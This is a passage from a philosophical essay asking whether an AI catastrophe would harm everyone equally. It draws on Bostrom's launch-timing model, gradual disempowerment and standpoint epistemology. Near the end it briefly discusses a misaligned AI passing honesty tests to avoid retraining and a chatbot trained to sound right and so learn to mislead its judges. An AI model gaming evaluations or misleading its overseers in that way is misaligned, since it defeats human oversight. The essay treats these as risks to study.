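On 31 March 2020, just after his brother tested positive for the coronavirus, New York governor Andrew Cuomo called it "the great equalizer". He had a point, since hardly anyone was immune to the new virus, and it soon put the British prime minister in intensive care.

The death rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that COVID-19 was an equalizer. The Office for National Statistics, the British government's statistical agency, found that between 1 March and 17 April 2020 the age-adjusted rate of deaths involving COVID-19 in England was 55.1 per 100,000 people in the most deprived areas and 25.3 in the least deprived. These figures compare areas, so they don't show exactly how poverty affected any one person. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published provisional age-adjusted rates for the whole of 2020. The rate was about 73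 per 100,000 for white Americans, 151 for Black Americans, 164 for Hispanic Americans and 188 for Native Americans. The rate for Asian Americans was slightly lower than for white Americans.

The four parts of exposure help to explain the gap. A bus driver couldn't work from home, so he was more likely than an accountant with a spare room to catch the virus, and to catch it early, before doctors had learned how to treat it. He was also more likely to share a small apartment and to have diabetes or heart disease already. The hazard was the same for both men, but nearly everything else was different. Age made a much bigger difference than income or race, which is why statisticians adjust for it.

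An engineered pathogen might leave less room for such differences. If it killed almost everyone it infected, good hospitals would help little, and the main protection would be staying away from other people, which is easier with savings and a house in the country. The weapons in *AI 2027* remove even that protection by spreading before anyone knows to stay away. A pandemic would therefore affect everyone in the same way only if it were both nearly always fatal and undetected until too late, and no known pandemic has been both.

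### Lifeboats and climate change

Historians had a version of this dispute before AI safety researchers did. In his 2009 essay *The Climate of History*, Chakrabarty wrote that the rich usually find a way out of economic crises, but that with climate change there are "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He pointed to drought in Australia and fires in wealthy California neighborhoods.

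In *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg of Lund University replied that Chakrabarty had overlooked differences in people's vulnerability. Hurricane Katrina affected Black and white neighborhoods in New Orleans differently, and sea level rise affects Bangladesh differently from the Netherlands. Malm and Hornborg expected the rich and privileged to have lifeboats for as long as human societies exist.

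Liu and colleagues also use New Orleans as an example, to show that people sometimes choose exposure. The city lies between the Gulf of Mexico, a lake and the Mississippi, and after Katrina the government spent billions on rebuilding it, knowing it would remain unsafe. They think such choices can be legitimate, because people care about their culture and history as well as their survival. But a family that stays because it can't afford to move has not chosen exposure in the same sense as one that stays for the city's culture.

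Chakrabarty answered objections of this kind in *Climate and Capital* by pointing out that warming depends on the quantity of gas, whoever emits it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks inequality fully explains climate change, but it doesn't defend the sentence about lifeboats, because it concerns what causes warming, not whom it hurts.

The fires Chakrabarty cited show only that warming can strike rich people. A homeowner whose insurance pays for a new house after a fire has had a lifeboat. Every outcome in which societies survive supports Malm and Hornborg's claim that the rich will have lifeboats, which applies only while societies last. Chakrabarty could still be right about warming severe enough to end organized societies.

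Loss of control over AI could follow the same pattern. People might lose their influence over events slowly, some decades before others. In that case, both what they had to lose and when they lost it would matter.

### Hazards in the Global South

Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that AI already exposes people in the Global South, roughly the poorer and formerly colonized countries, to risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the usual stories about superintelligence. Their essay, which the AI Now Institute published, applies Liu and colleagues' idea that vulnerability and exposure help to determine what counts as an existential risk to differences between societies.

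They give military, economic and environmental examples. Rich countries develop weapons that select targets with little human control and use them mostly in poorer ones. A United Nations panel reported that such weapons were used against retreating forces in Libya. Companies that had moved work abroad can replace it with software. Call centers employ many people in the Philippines and elsewhere, and according to one report, the share of work done by chatbots rose from under 10 percent before COVID-19 to almost 25 percent in 2021. Poorer countries also supply many of the minerals that AI hardware needs and take in much of the electronic waste, and they have weaker agencies to limit the damage.

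One objection is that none of this is extinction, and mass suffering that humanity can recover from isn't existential in Bostrom's sense either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes his standard as unnecessarily high. Even if his definition is too narrow, that doesn't make the harms in the essay as large as human extinction. A call center worker who loses her job may be in serious trouble, and even in danger if she has no savings and no state support, but she isn't facing the death of her whole species. The essay has no casualty count or estimate that would support "equivalent magnitude".

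Singh and Vale have two better replies. One uses Bostrom's category of flawed realization, in which humanity reaches a high level of technology in a way that is dismal and can't be put right. They suggest that avoiding a hostile superintelligence in a way that led to ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people would fit this description. If so, some existential catastrophes would be unequal by definition, because they consist partly in some people benefiting in ways that harm others. The misery would have to be permanent, though, and they don't show that it would be.

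The other reply is that a danger can be existential for a people without being existential for humanity. A war fought with autonomous weapons might destroy a small nation, and its people would find little comfort in the survival of the species. This seems right, but the universality argument concerns only catastrophes that reach everyone. Singh and Vale's cases show how much the harm from AI depends on where one lives, without weakening the claim about human extinction.

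### How much of the danger is equal

People are roughly equally exposed to sudden and total extinction, whether the cause is a physics accident or an AI that kills everyone before they notice. The race ending comes close to this in its last few hours. In the other cases, people differ in when or how they are struck, and if there are survivors, in whether they are struck at all. Someone who says that AI catastrophe threatens everyone alike is therefore making a claim about probabilities. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks that one such catastrophe in five would be sudden and total. Her premise then holds for only 2 of those 10 percentage points. For it to cover most of the danger, she would need to think that more than half of AI catastrophes would be sudden and total.

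Critics of AI safety shouldn't assume that the poor are always more exposed to a catastrophe. AI researchers are among the first to die in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a nuclear winter would harm Australia less than Canada, and COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old. We have to work out which groups are most exposed to each catastrophe, and then whether being struck early teaches them anything about the danger.

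## Would everyone lose the same?

Suppose a bank fails, its deposits are uninsured, and every account goes to zero. A customer who had $200,000 and a customer who had $200 now have the same balance, but the first has lost a thousand times as much. The second may still be in worse trouble if the $200 was for food. When a catastrophe leaves everybody with nothing, their losses are equal only if they would otherwise have had equal amounts.

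Extinction would leave everyone with nothing, but that doesn't mean everyone would lose the same. This matters less for the universality argument than for McCoy's idea that the people a danger hurts most will fight hardest.

### Years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people now alive. The launch might kill everyone, but it might also lead to cures for aging and every disease, and about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. He therefore thinks a launch is more like a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette.

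He takes a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome only by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves the main alternative, an impersonal view that also counts everyone who might be born later, for future work.

In the simplest version of his model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. Let *L*₀ be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number if the launch goes well, and *x* the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives the person an expected (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ years, which is more than *L*₀ whenever

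*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age of people alive today. For *L*₁ he uses 1,400 years. About 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in rich countries, and someone who kept that risk forever would live about 1/0.0007 years on average. With these figures the limit is 97 percent. A launch with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would still raise average remaining life expectancy, from 40 years to 56. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that *L*₁ was 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

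These are averages for the whole world, and individuals can differ from them widely. In an invented example that is not Bostrom's, a man has 10 years left to live and a woman has 50. If a successful launch would leave each of them with 60 years, he would gain from it at any risk below 83 percent, but she would gain only at a risk below 17 percent. A launch with a 50 percent risk would raise his life expectancy from 10 more years to 30 and cut hers from 50 to 30.

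If the launch instead promised each of them 1,400 years, his limit would be 99.3 percent and hers 96.4 percent. They would then disagree only about launches that were almost certain to kill them both. The gap between their limits is the difference in their remaining years divided by *L*₁, so it shrinks as *L*₁ grows.

The gap would also change if superintelligence added the same 20 years to every life instead of bringing everyone up to 60, or if people valued a year of life less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years, while the woman's 50 years are worth 20 and the man's 10 are worth almost 8. The table gives the highest risk at which each of them would gain from a launch.

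| If the launch goes well | Man with 10 years left | Woman with 50 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Each has 60 years left | 83% | 17% |
| Each gains 20 years | 67% | 29% |
| Each has 1,400 years left | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| Each has 1,400 years left, discounted at 3% a year | 76% | 39% |

Even without discounting, the two of them agree about the 1,400 years only because they must choose between now and never. In Bostrom's fuller models people can wait while safety research brings the risk down. If *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly rates of death before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

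(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone with the average 40 years left should wait a little over nine years. The man should wait only about four months, and he would accept a 48 percent risk of killing everyone, because he will probably be dead before the risk falls much further. The woman should wait about eleven years, until the risk is down to 15 percent. They have a serious conflict of interest, although the launch would treat them the same way.

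The two would each lose 1,400 years if the alternative to extinction were a superintelligence launch that went well. If the alternative were life as it is now, she would lose five times as much as he would. The claim that everyone would lose the same from extinction is therefore easiest to defend for people who expect a launch to go well.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Poverty matters partly because he also weighs the quality of life, multiplying *L*₀/*L*₁ by the quality of life now divided by its quality after a launch. If two people have 40 years left and a launch would give them each 60, the limit is 33 percent for the one whose life would stay about as good and 67 percent for the one whose life would become twice as good.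 He doesn't predict that the groups he lists will ask for an earlier launch, since they may hold different beliefs about the risk or worry about their grandchildren.

He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This makes the best launch date earlier, because the worse off have less to lose and many of them can't wait for better odds. Poor countries are not an exception, despite their young populations, because their life expectancy is lower, in the extreme case by more than 25 years at birth. The gap in average remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

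The view Bostrom calls the "full cup" would push the launch date back. It holds that a person who has lived about seventy years gains little from more. The old would then have almost nothing to lose or gain, and the young, who might miss their seventy years, would have the strongest claim. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it comes from the pain and loneliness that often go with old age today, which a successful launch would remove.

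All of this assumes that everyone gets the benefits. If only the richest tenth received the treatment and everyone else still expected 40 years, the richest tenth would gain at any risk below 97 percent. For the rest, any risk at all would be a loss, because *L*₁ would be no greater than *L*₀. Yet the population as a whole would expect an average of 176 years after a successful launch, and the formula applied to that average gives a limit of 77 percent. So poor people have reason to want an early launch only if they can count on a share of the benefits. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in the launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves those questions out of his paper.

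Bostrom notes in a footnote that *x* could stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years would then also satisfy the formula, because the average would be 42 years per person. Most people would find this much worse than a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. The average also doesn't depend on who the survivors would be.

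### What people care about besides their own years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more willing to gamble than a student, but he writes that he worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, mostly measures their well-being rather than their preferences, and doesn't mention consent. He thinks that anyone who launches a superintelligence should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

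Bostrom could answer that he states his assumptions openly and says his models don't by themselves support any policy. Häggström expects this answer and calls it a motte-and-bailey, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Häggström has a point about how people may use the paper, because readers will remember the surgery more easily than the restriction to existing people. But the calculation can be worth doing even for someone who rejects that restriction, because it shows how much the restriction matters.

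The objection about wants matters more for the question of equal loss. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible, because people care about more than their own remaining years. A woman of ninety who has spent her life keeping a small language alive might lose only three years of life to extinction, but it would also destroy everything she had worked for. She might reasonably say that she would lose more than a healthy man of thirty who cares mainly about himself.

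Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for others to roughly cancel out, because old people care about their grandchildren, who would gain from a later launch, and young people care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier one. This may be right for living relatives, but as Häggström points out, it leaves out anyone who cares about generations not yet born.

On an impersonal view, those generations count directly, whether or not anyone now alive cares about them. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, with people living to about 80, about a trillion people would be born in that time. The 8.2 billion now alive would then make up less than 1 percent of those with something at stake, and the differences between the old and the young would hardly affect the total. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that from an impersonal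 point of view even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk. His two papers are consistent because they count different people.

Both views have critics. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the claim that extinction matters so much morally that the ordinary ways of judging a policy don't apply to AI. The usual objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait a year and have a different child with a wonderful life. If they don't wait, they make nobody worse off, because the first child would otherwise not have existed, yet many people think they have done wrong. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* reports that a growing number of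 philosophers now accept that the couple may have the first child, while others have built versions of the view that avoid this verdict. It presents a new dilemma for both groups.

The universality argument doesn't require settling this dispute. On an impersonal view, most of what extinction destroys belongs to people who don't exist yet. Inequalities among the living then matter less, but they remain, since the man still loses 10 years and the woman 50.

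### Two ways of losing control

Bostrom's simple model allows only two results of launching a superintelligence, either success or everyone's death. He adds that people might well survive a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. Years of life would then be a poor measure of their loss, because they would still be living, but in a world that AI systems controlled.

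Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, which most writers on the subject have in mind, the catastrophe is an abrupt event on a huge scale. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, to which each emission adds only a little.

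She illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise make dangerous pathogens, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilization alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

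In a decisive catastrophe, everyone might live an ordinary life until the day they lose everything. An accumulative one takes years, and its smaller disruptions affect particular people. Kasirzadeh expects the economic benefits to go disproportionately to those who have the resources to adapt. A bookkeeper whose job disappeared in 2031 and a software investor who doubled his money that year might both lose everything in the final collapse, but the bookkeeper's nine years before it would have been much worse. If those years are part of the catastrophe, as the accumulative hypothesis implies, the two didn't lose the same.

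### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. They think governments, markets and culture serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and in the United States about 60 percent of national income goes to labor. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they rely on most people obeying the law without being forced to.

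This dependence has done a lot for ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues cite historians and political scientists who think states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They contrast these states with rentier states, which live on outside income, usually from oil. Because a rentier state doesn't depend on taxing its citizens, it can take less notice of them.

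AI could make many more states resemble this. Companies that let AI systems make decisions would outcompete those that insisted on human oversight, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals in the same way. As wages shrank, the state would come to depend on AI firms' profits for revenue. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. The obvious remedies could also make things worse. If the government paid everyone an income out of AI profits, for example, citizens would depend more than ever on a state that had less need of them.

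Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even rich, but their share of influence shrinks. Their example is the position of Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy around them is growing, for instance because AI firms have bid up the price of land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI takes over the jobs that people could live on and they can no longer pay for necessities. In its account, nobody intends this result, which comes from the actions of many agents rather than a single event.

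The weak point in both accounts is that people might resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the danger and ignores feedback that would hold it back. He expects strikes, political movements and conflict, because societies facing mass unemployment don't usually slide towards disaster without opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think competition would gradually push aside those who resisted. Neither side has evidence to settle the matter, since no society has yet been through anything like this.

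If Jedlička is right, the losses would probably be more unequal. Resistance works best for people who already have some power, such as voters in rich democracies and members of strong unions. They might protect themselves for decades after others had lost their influence.

### Who has control to lose

Kulveit and colleagues write about the influence of humanity as a whole, and say explicitly that they aren't claiming present institutions are just. Individuals have very different shares of that influence. Imagine four people. The first is a nurse in Denmark, who votes, pays taxes and can go on strike. The second is a foreign construction worker in an oil-rich monarchy, who has no vote and would probably be deported if he tried to strike. The third is a citizen of the same monarchy, whose government pays for her schooling and housing out of oil money and doesn't need her taxes. The fourth is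 an early investor in a large AI company.

If institutions stopped needing people, the nurse would lose the most influence of the kind Kulveit's group has in mind. The citizen of the monarchy would lose less, because she already lives under a government that could largely manage without her. The construction worker has hardly any influence, but he would lose the wages that support his family, which may be a worse loss than the nurse's. The investor would gain at first, because the owners of AI firms would receive much of the income that used to go to workers. He would lose control only later, if AI systems also came to make the decisions about his money.

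Even people without power have some control to lose, so loss of control is a worry for them too. A subject of a dictatorship has no vote, but the dictator still needs soldiers who will obey him and has to fear an uprising, and both somewhat limit what he can do to his subjects. An automated army would remove those limits.

People without power would also lose the chance to gain it. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships for decades, and Kulveit and colleagues think that the need to educate people and give them legal rights did much to make them democratic after two generations. A dictator whose economy ran on AI would have much less reason to educate anyone. A young woman under such a government would lose the chance that her children might win the vote she never had. It is hard to say whether this loss is greater or smaller than the nurse's, and I would not trust a formula to settle it.

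## Where better insight into a danger can come from

The universality argument assumes that social position can improve people's insight into a danger only by exposing them to it differently from others. The stokers on the leaking ship are an invented example of how this could be false, but standpoint theorists have proposed several ways that position helps real people know things. Tilton lists better evidence, stronger incentives to look for it, concepts that make a situation clearer, and experiences that prompt people to consider explanations others overlook. Other writers add that people without power often have to understand the world of the powerful as well as their own. The assumption is true only if all of these depend on unequal exposure to the danger.

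### First-hand evidence

People who work close to a problem can notice things that others miss. AI companies, for example, pay people to compare a chatbot's answers and mark the better one, and then train the chatbot to give more answers of that kind. Suppose an annotator in Nairobi has one minute for each pair of answers, when checking the facts would take five. She marks the more confident answer, and so do most of her colleagues. An engineer in San Francisco sees that the annotators agree 90 percent of the time and concludes that their ratings are sound. The annotator knows that they agree because they use the same shortcut, and that the company is therefore training its chatbot to sound right whether or not it is.

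This matters for safety because a system that learns to please its judges may also learn to mislead them. The annotator has evidence about one possible cause of a loss of control, even though a catastrophe might not reach her any sooner than the engineer. Her job gives her this evidence, and the company put the job in Nairobi because wages are lower there. The engineer could get the same evidence by giving some annotators ten minutes and comparing the results, but he would first have to suspect a problem.

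People can easily ask the wrong person for such evidence. In *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022), a Jacobin interview, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticizes the advice, often given by activists and academics, that privileged people should "pass the mic" to marginalized people. He thinks the practice caricatures marginalized people and gives too much influence to the elite members of their groups. A company that wanted a Kenyan view of its chatbot might well invite a Kenyan lawyer who trained in London and has never rated an answer. She would be no more likely than the engineer to know about the shortcut.

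Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post about whom to ask when investigating oppression, offers a sensible way round this. It treats social position as a proxy for useful experience, incentives and contact with other people who know. If all we know about two people is that one belongs to an oppressed group, we should ask that one. Once we know what each of them has been through, knowing their groups adds little. Suppose 30% of the company's Kenyan contacts have rated answers, compared with 2% of its American contacts. Someone who knows only their nationalities should call a Kenyan, but someone with the payroll should call whoever did the rating, including the Americans.

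### Concepts

Evidence is hard to use without words for it. In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) discusses Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University in the 1970s. An eminent academic would deliberately brush against her while reaching for papers. Neither Wood nor the women who later met to compare such experiences had a name for this until they settled on "sexual harassment". In *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, Flanigan (2022) criticizes the way people use standpoint theory, but accepts that harassment became recognizable as a distinct wrong only once women took part in discussions about working conditions.

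The example also shows that people without power may lack words for their own experience, as Wood did before anyone had named hers. Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* that the powerful have an unfair advantage in structuring our understanding of the social world, which can leave the powerless worse off as knowers. Marginalized people may therefore start behind, and get ahead only after a good deal of work together.

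Their lead may not last either, since anyone can learn a concept once someone has worked it out. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, treats achieving a standpoint as a kind of training that people who never had the experiences can also take. Men can learn what sexual harassment is, for example, and most employers now have a policy on it.

AI researchers worked out most of the concepts in AI safety themselves, but other groups may have had some of them earlier. Trade unionists know about working to rule, a protest in which employees follow every written instruction exactly and work slows to a stop, because written instructions never cover everything an employer wants. AI researchers worry about systems that likewise follow their instructions literally and defeat the purpose. A railway worker who had taken part in such a protest might understand this worry at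 once, but researchers already have the concept, so it gives him no advantage here. A group's concepts are more likely to help where the field still has no good word for something, which may be true of some of the losses that a gradual loss of control would bring.

### Living in two worlds

A live-in housekeeper has to know how her employers talk, what annoys them and when they are about to quarrel, but they can manage without knowing where she goes on Sundays. W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in 1903 of the "double consciousness" of Black Americans, who had to see themselves through white people's eyes as well as their own. The writer bell hooks described growing up in a small Kentucky town where Black people crossed the railroad tracks to work for white families and crossed back at night, and so came to know both sides. This skill involves feelings as well as facts. Walter and Mossner (2026), in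 *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether being oppressed can also bring an emotional, or "affective", advantage.

The housekeeper's advantage depends on unequal power, not unequal exposure to danger. She has to please her employers and they don't have to please her, so she would know them better than they know her even if a gas explosion would kill everyone in the house.

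Small countries may be in a similar position on AI. An official in Accra whose ministry runs on American software has to keep track of decisions made in Washington and San Francisco, where few people keep track of decisions made in Accra. She might be among the first to notice that the ministry could no longer pay its staff if the software company switched off the service. Her insight would be relevant to passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so much that they can't take back control of decisions.

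But people on the edge of the powerful world see only the parts they have to deal with. In *You Just Won't Understand*, an interview in Persuasion, Yascha Mounk asks the philosopher Fraser what relevant knowledge oppressed people miss because other groups exclude them. Fraser replies that scholars in this debate are very aware of the harm that disadvantage does to people as knowers. The housekeeper serves dinner but doesn't go along to the bank. The official in Accra reads the company's announcements but doesn't see the tests that came before them. AI developers do much of their most consequential work in places where few outsiders have a reason to be, so being on the edge probably teaches people more about the effects of the developers' power than about their systems.

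### A motive to find out

People who suffer from an arrangement have a reason to learn how it works, while people who benefit may have a reason not to. A 2016 Pew Research Center poll found that 88 percent of Black Americans, but only 50 percent of white Americans, believed that the police treat Black people less fairly. Kinney and Bright cite the poll in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* and suggest an unusual explanation for this kind of ignorance. They argue that some privileged people might rationally turn down evidence of their privilege even if they had to give up nothing to get it.

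This is surprising because the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free information can never lower the average result people expect if they always choose the option with the best average result, since at worst it leaves their choice unchanged.

Kinney and Bright give the example of John, a white man who wants to take a train. A ticket costs $50. He could borrow his roommate's pass for free, but he would have to pay a $250 fine if a conductor looked at it closely. John thinks there is a 20 percent chance that conductors go easy on white passengers. If they do, the chance of a close look is 10 percent, and if they don't, it is 50 percent. He therefore puts the overall chance of a close look at 42 percent, so using the pass would cost him $105 on average, and he buys a ticket.

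Now suppose somebody offers to tell him whether conductors favor white passengers. If they do, the pass would cost him only $25 on average, and he would borrow it. If they don't, he would buy a ticket as before. His average loss would be 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $25, or $45, so he should be willing to pay up to $5 for the information.

That assumes John cares only about averages. Kinney and Bright then suppose that he is risk-averse, using a model by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad results more weight than their probability. For each possible loss, John squares the chance of doing at least that well. If he accepts the information, he has a 98 percent chance of losing $50 or less, which he treats as 96.04 percent, and an 18 percent chance of losing nothing, which he treats as 3.24 percent. He finds the other weights by subtraction.

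| What happens if John accepts the information | Loss | Probability | Weight if he is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductors favor him, and he rides free | $0 | 18% | 3.24% |
| Conductors don't favor him, and he buys a ticket | $50 | 80% | 92.8% |
| Conductors favor him, but one looks closely at his pass | $250 | 2% | 3.96% |
| Overall loss | | $45 | $56.30 |

John weights the fine at almost twice its probability and the free ride at less than a fifth of its probability. Accepting the information therefore looks $6.30 worse to him than buying a ticket for $50, and he would pay up to $6.30 to avoid it. He can't easily get round this by learning the truth and resolving to buy a ticket anyway, because once he knew that conductors favored him, the pass would look slightly better than the ticket, with a weighted loss of $47.50.

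Kinney and Bright compare John with Kelly, a person of color with the same attitude to money and risk. Conductors would look closely at her pass often enough that she would buy a ticket whether or not they favored white people. Learning whether they do could neither tempt her to gamble nor save her money, so in this model she has no reason to avoid the truth or to seek it. The model may explain why some privileged people stay ignorant, but it doesn't explain why disadvantaged people would find out more.

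Kinney and Bright present this only as a possible explanation. It requires privileged people to overestimate their own chance of punishment, and Kinney and Bright know of no study that has tested whether they do so more than others. Yong's *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance* shows that the result is also fragile, because it depends on how risk-averse John is, what he believed beforehand and how likely he thinks he is to need the information. If John raised his chances to the power of 1.1 instead of squaring them, accepting the information would look like a loss of about $46.80, and he would want it. He would also want it if he still squared them but thought there was only a 50 percent chance that he would take the train. Accepting the information would then look like a loss of $36.58, against $37.50 for refusing. Yong concludes that educating elites is less hopeless than Kinney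 and Bright suggest.

The model concerns people's ignorance of their own privilege, and it carries over to dangerous technology only in part. John would normally make the safe choice, and the information might lead him to gamble, whereas an AI company would normally release its product, and a safety test might lead it to wait. Suppose a disaster would cost the company $250 million, a delay would cost $50 million, and one model in ten has a flaw that causes a disaster. With the same squared weights, releasing without a test looks like a loss of $47.5 million, so the company would rather release than delay. With a perfect test, and a delay only when it finds a flaw, the loss would look like $9.5 million, so risk aversion gives this company a strong reason to run the test.

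The company could lose its reason to run the test if other people bear the cost. If it expected to pay only $20 million of the damage and its customers the rest, it would release the model whatever the test showed, so the test would be worthless to it. The customers would have a much stronger motive to know. For ordinary harms, then, unequal exposure does produce an unequal motive to find out. The universality argument is stronger for extinction, because the company's managers would die too. Even so, people who face the same risk can have different reasons to avoid looking into it. A manager who will become rich if the release goes ahead has a reason that an annotator on an hourly wage doesn't have.

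### Whether oppression itself gives an advantage

The philosopher Lidal Dror concluded that oppressed people tend to have an epistemic advantage concerning the systems that oppress them, because they usually have more relevant experience and more motivation. But the advantage is contingent, since other people can gather the same evidence and develop the same interest. His main reason, which Vanello quotes, is that claims about oppression are generally "objectively analyzable claims about certain structural relations". For example, anyone can look at the leases to see whether a landlord charges Black tenants more. Dror therefore blames privileged people for their ignorance, much as Tilton does.

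Vanello agrees with that but thinks that victims of a wrong can understand something about it that nobody else can. A historian of the Holocaust may know far more than a survivor about how the genocide came about, but only the survivor can say what it means to live a life shaped by it. The pain the genocide caused survivors is part of what made it evil, so their testimony is about the wrong itself as well as their feelings. Vanello explicitly doesn't claim that this makes survivors better placed overall.

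If Vanello is right, some understanding is open only to people who have suffered. Nobody would survive extinction to gain that understanding, but many people would live through a slow loss of control. Some may already be experiencing this on a small scale, such as a man who has lost his welfare payments to a program that no official can explain. He may understand better than a researcher what it is like when nobody can reverse a decision, but he still wouldn't know whether future systems will make such decisions common.

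Flanigan makes a related point in arguing against what she calls the standpoint expectation, the practice of asking speakers to disclose their social position and then believing them more or less because of it. She grants that oppression can be a source of knowledge but objects to treating it as a credential. She has found no general evidence that being oppressed makes people better at finding the truth, and she adds that knowing what oppression is like doesn't tell someone what to do about it. The practice also rewards people who misdescribe their backgrounds, and it may lead a thoughtful listener to pay more attention to who is speaking than to what they say.

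Her example of jury selection is weaker. Judges often dismiss victims of violence from juries in murder and assault trials because they expect them to weigh the evidence badly. That shows what judges believe, not that they are right. A juror also has to be fair to one defendant, which is a different task from understanding how violence happens. A woman who has lived with a violent husband may be a poor juror in an assault trial but still give excellent advice on designing a shelter.

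Flanigan's criticism works well against anyone who argues that a group has insight into AI because it is oppressed. It doesn't weaken the case for listening to the annotator in Nairobi, who has seen how people produce the ratings. Nor does it show that AI companies already listen to such people enough. Fazelpour and Fleisher, who criticize majority votes for discarding such people's labels, argue that disagreement can improve results on objective tasks as well as political or ethical ones. They recommend collecting people's reasons along with their verdicts. If the company asked its annotators for their reasons, some might mention time pressure.

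### What nobody can see or feel

The best case against privilege starts from Beck's account of how dangers have changed. Beck repeats a report that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on its fumes rather than drowning. Anyone could smell that the river was dangerous, and the people who lived beside it could tell best. But radioactivity has no smell. Beck held that modern hazards like it exist at first only in people's knowledge of them, so the victims have to rely on experts to learn that they are victims.

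A misaligned AI system might be harder to detect than radiation, which instruments can measure. Suppose a company tests a system for honesty, and an honest system would pass 99 times in 100. A system that was pursuing some other goal, and understood that failing would get it retrained, might pass just as often. The result should then leave the company exactly as confident as before that the system is honest. Researchers are trying to find better tests, for instance by examining a system's internal workings. If they can't yet reliably tell what a system is aiming at, a user who has had bad experiences with chatbots can't either.

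The case against epistemic privilege about extinction is strong, partly because nobody survives an extinction to learn from it. People learn many things from living with poverty and discrimination, but it is hard to see how they could learn whether an AI system is hiding its goals, so we should not expect marginalized people to know better than others on that question.

Even if a danger threatens everyone, experts have better insight into it when other people depend on them to detect it. They owe that insight partly to where they work and what their employers let them see. Beck adds that risks which exist only as knowledge are easy to magnify or play down, and some of the people who define them have an interest in the definition.

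Experts may depend on everyone else too. Beck complains that scientists examine pollutants one at a time, even though an amount that seems insignificant in one product may matter a great deal when a person takes it in from many. A chemist can measure the lead in a fish, but she needs to ask the fisherman's wife how often the family eats it, what they drink, and whether her husband also strips old paint in the winter. Similarly, a safety researcher may know how often a system makes a certain mistake in tests, but have to learn from a nurse who has never heard of misalignment that a hospital has stopped double-checking the system's answers because half the night staff have left.

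### Inside the company and outside it

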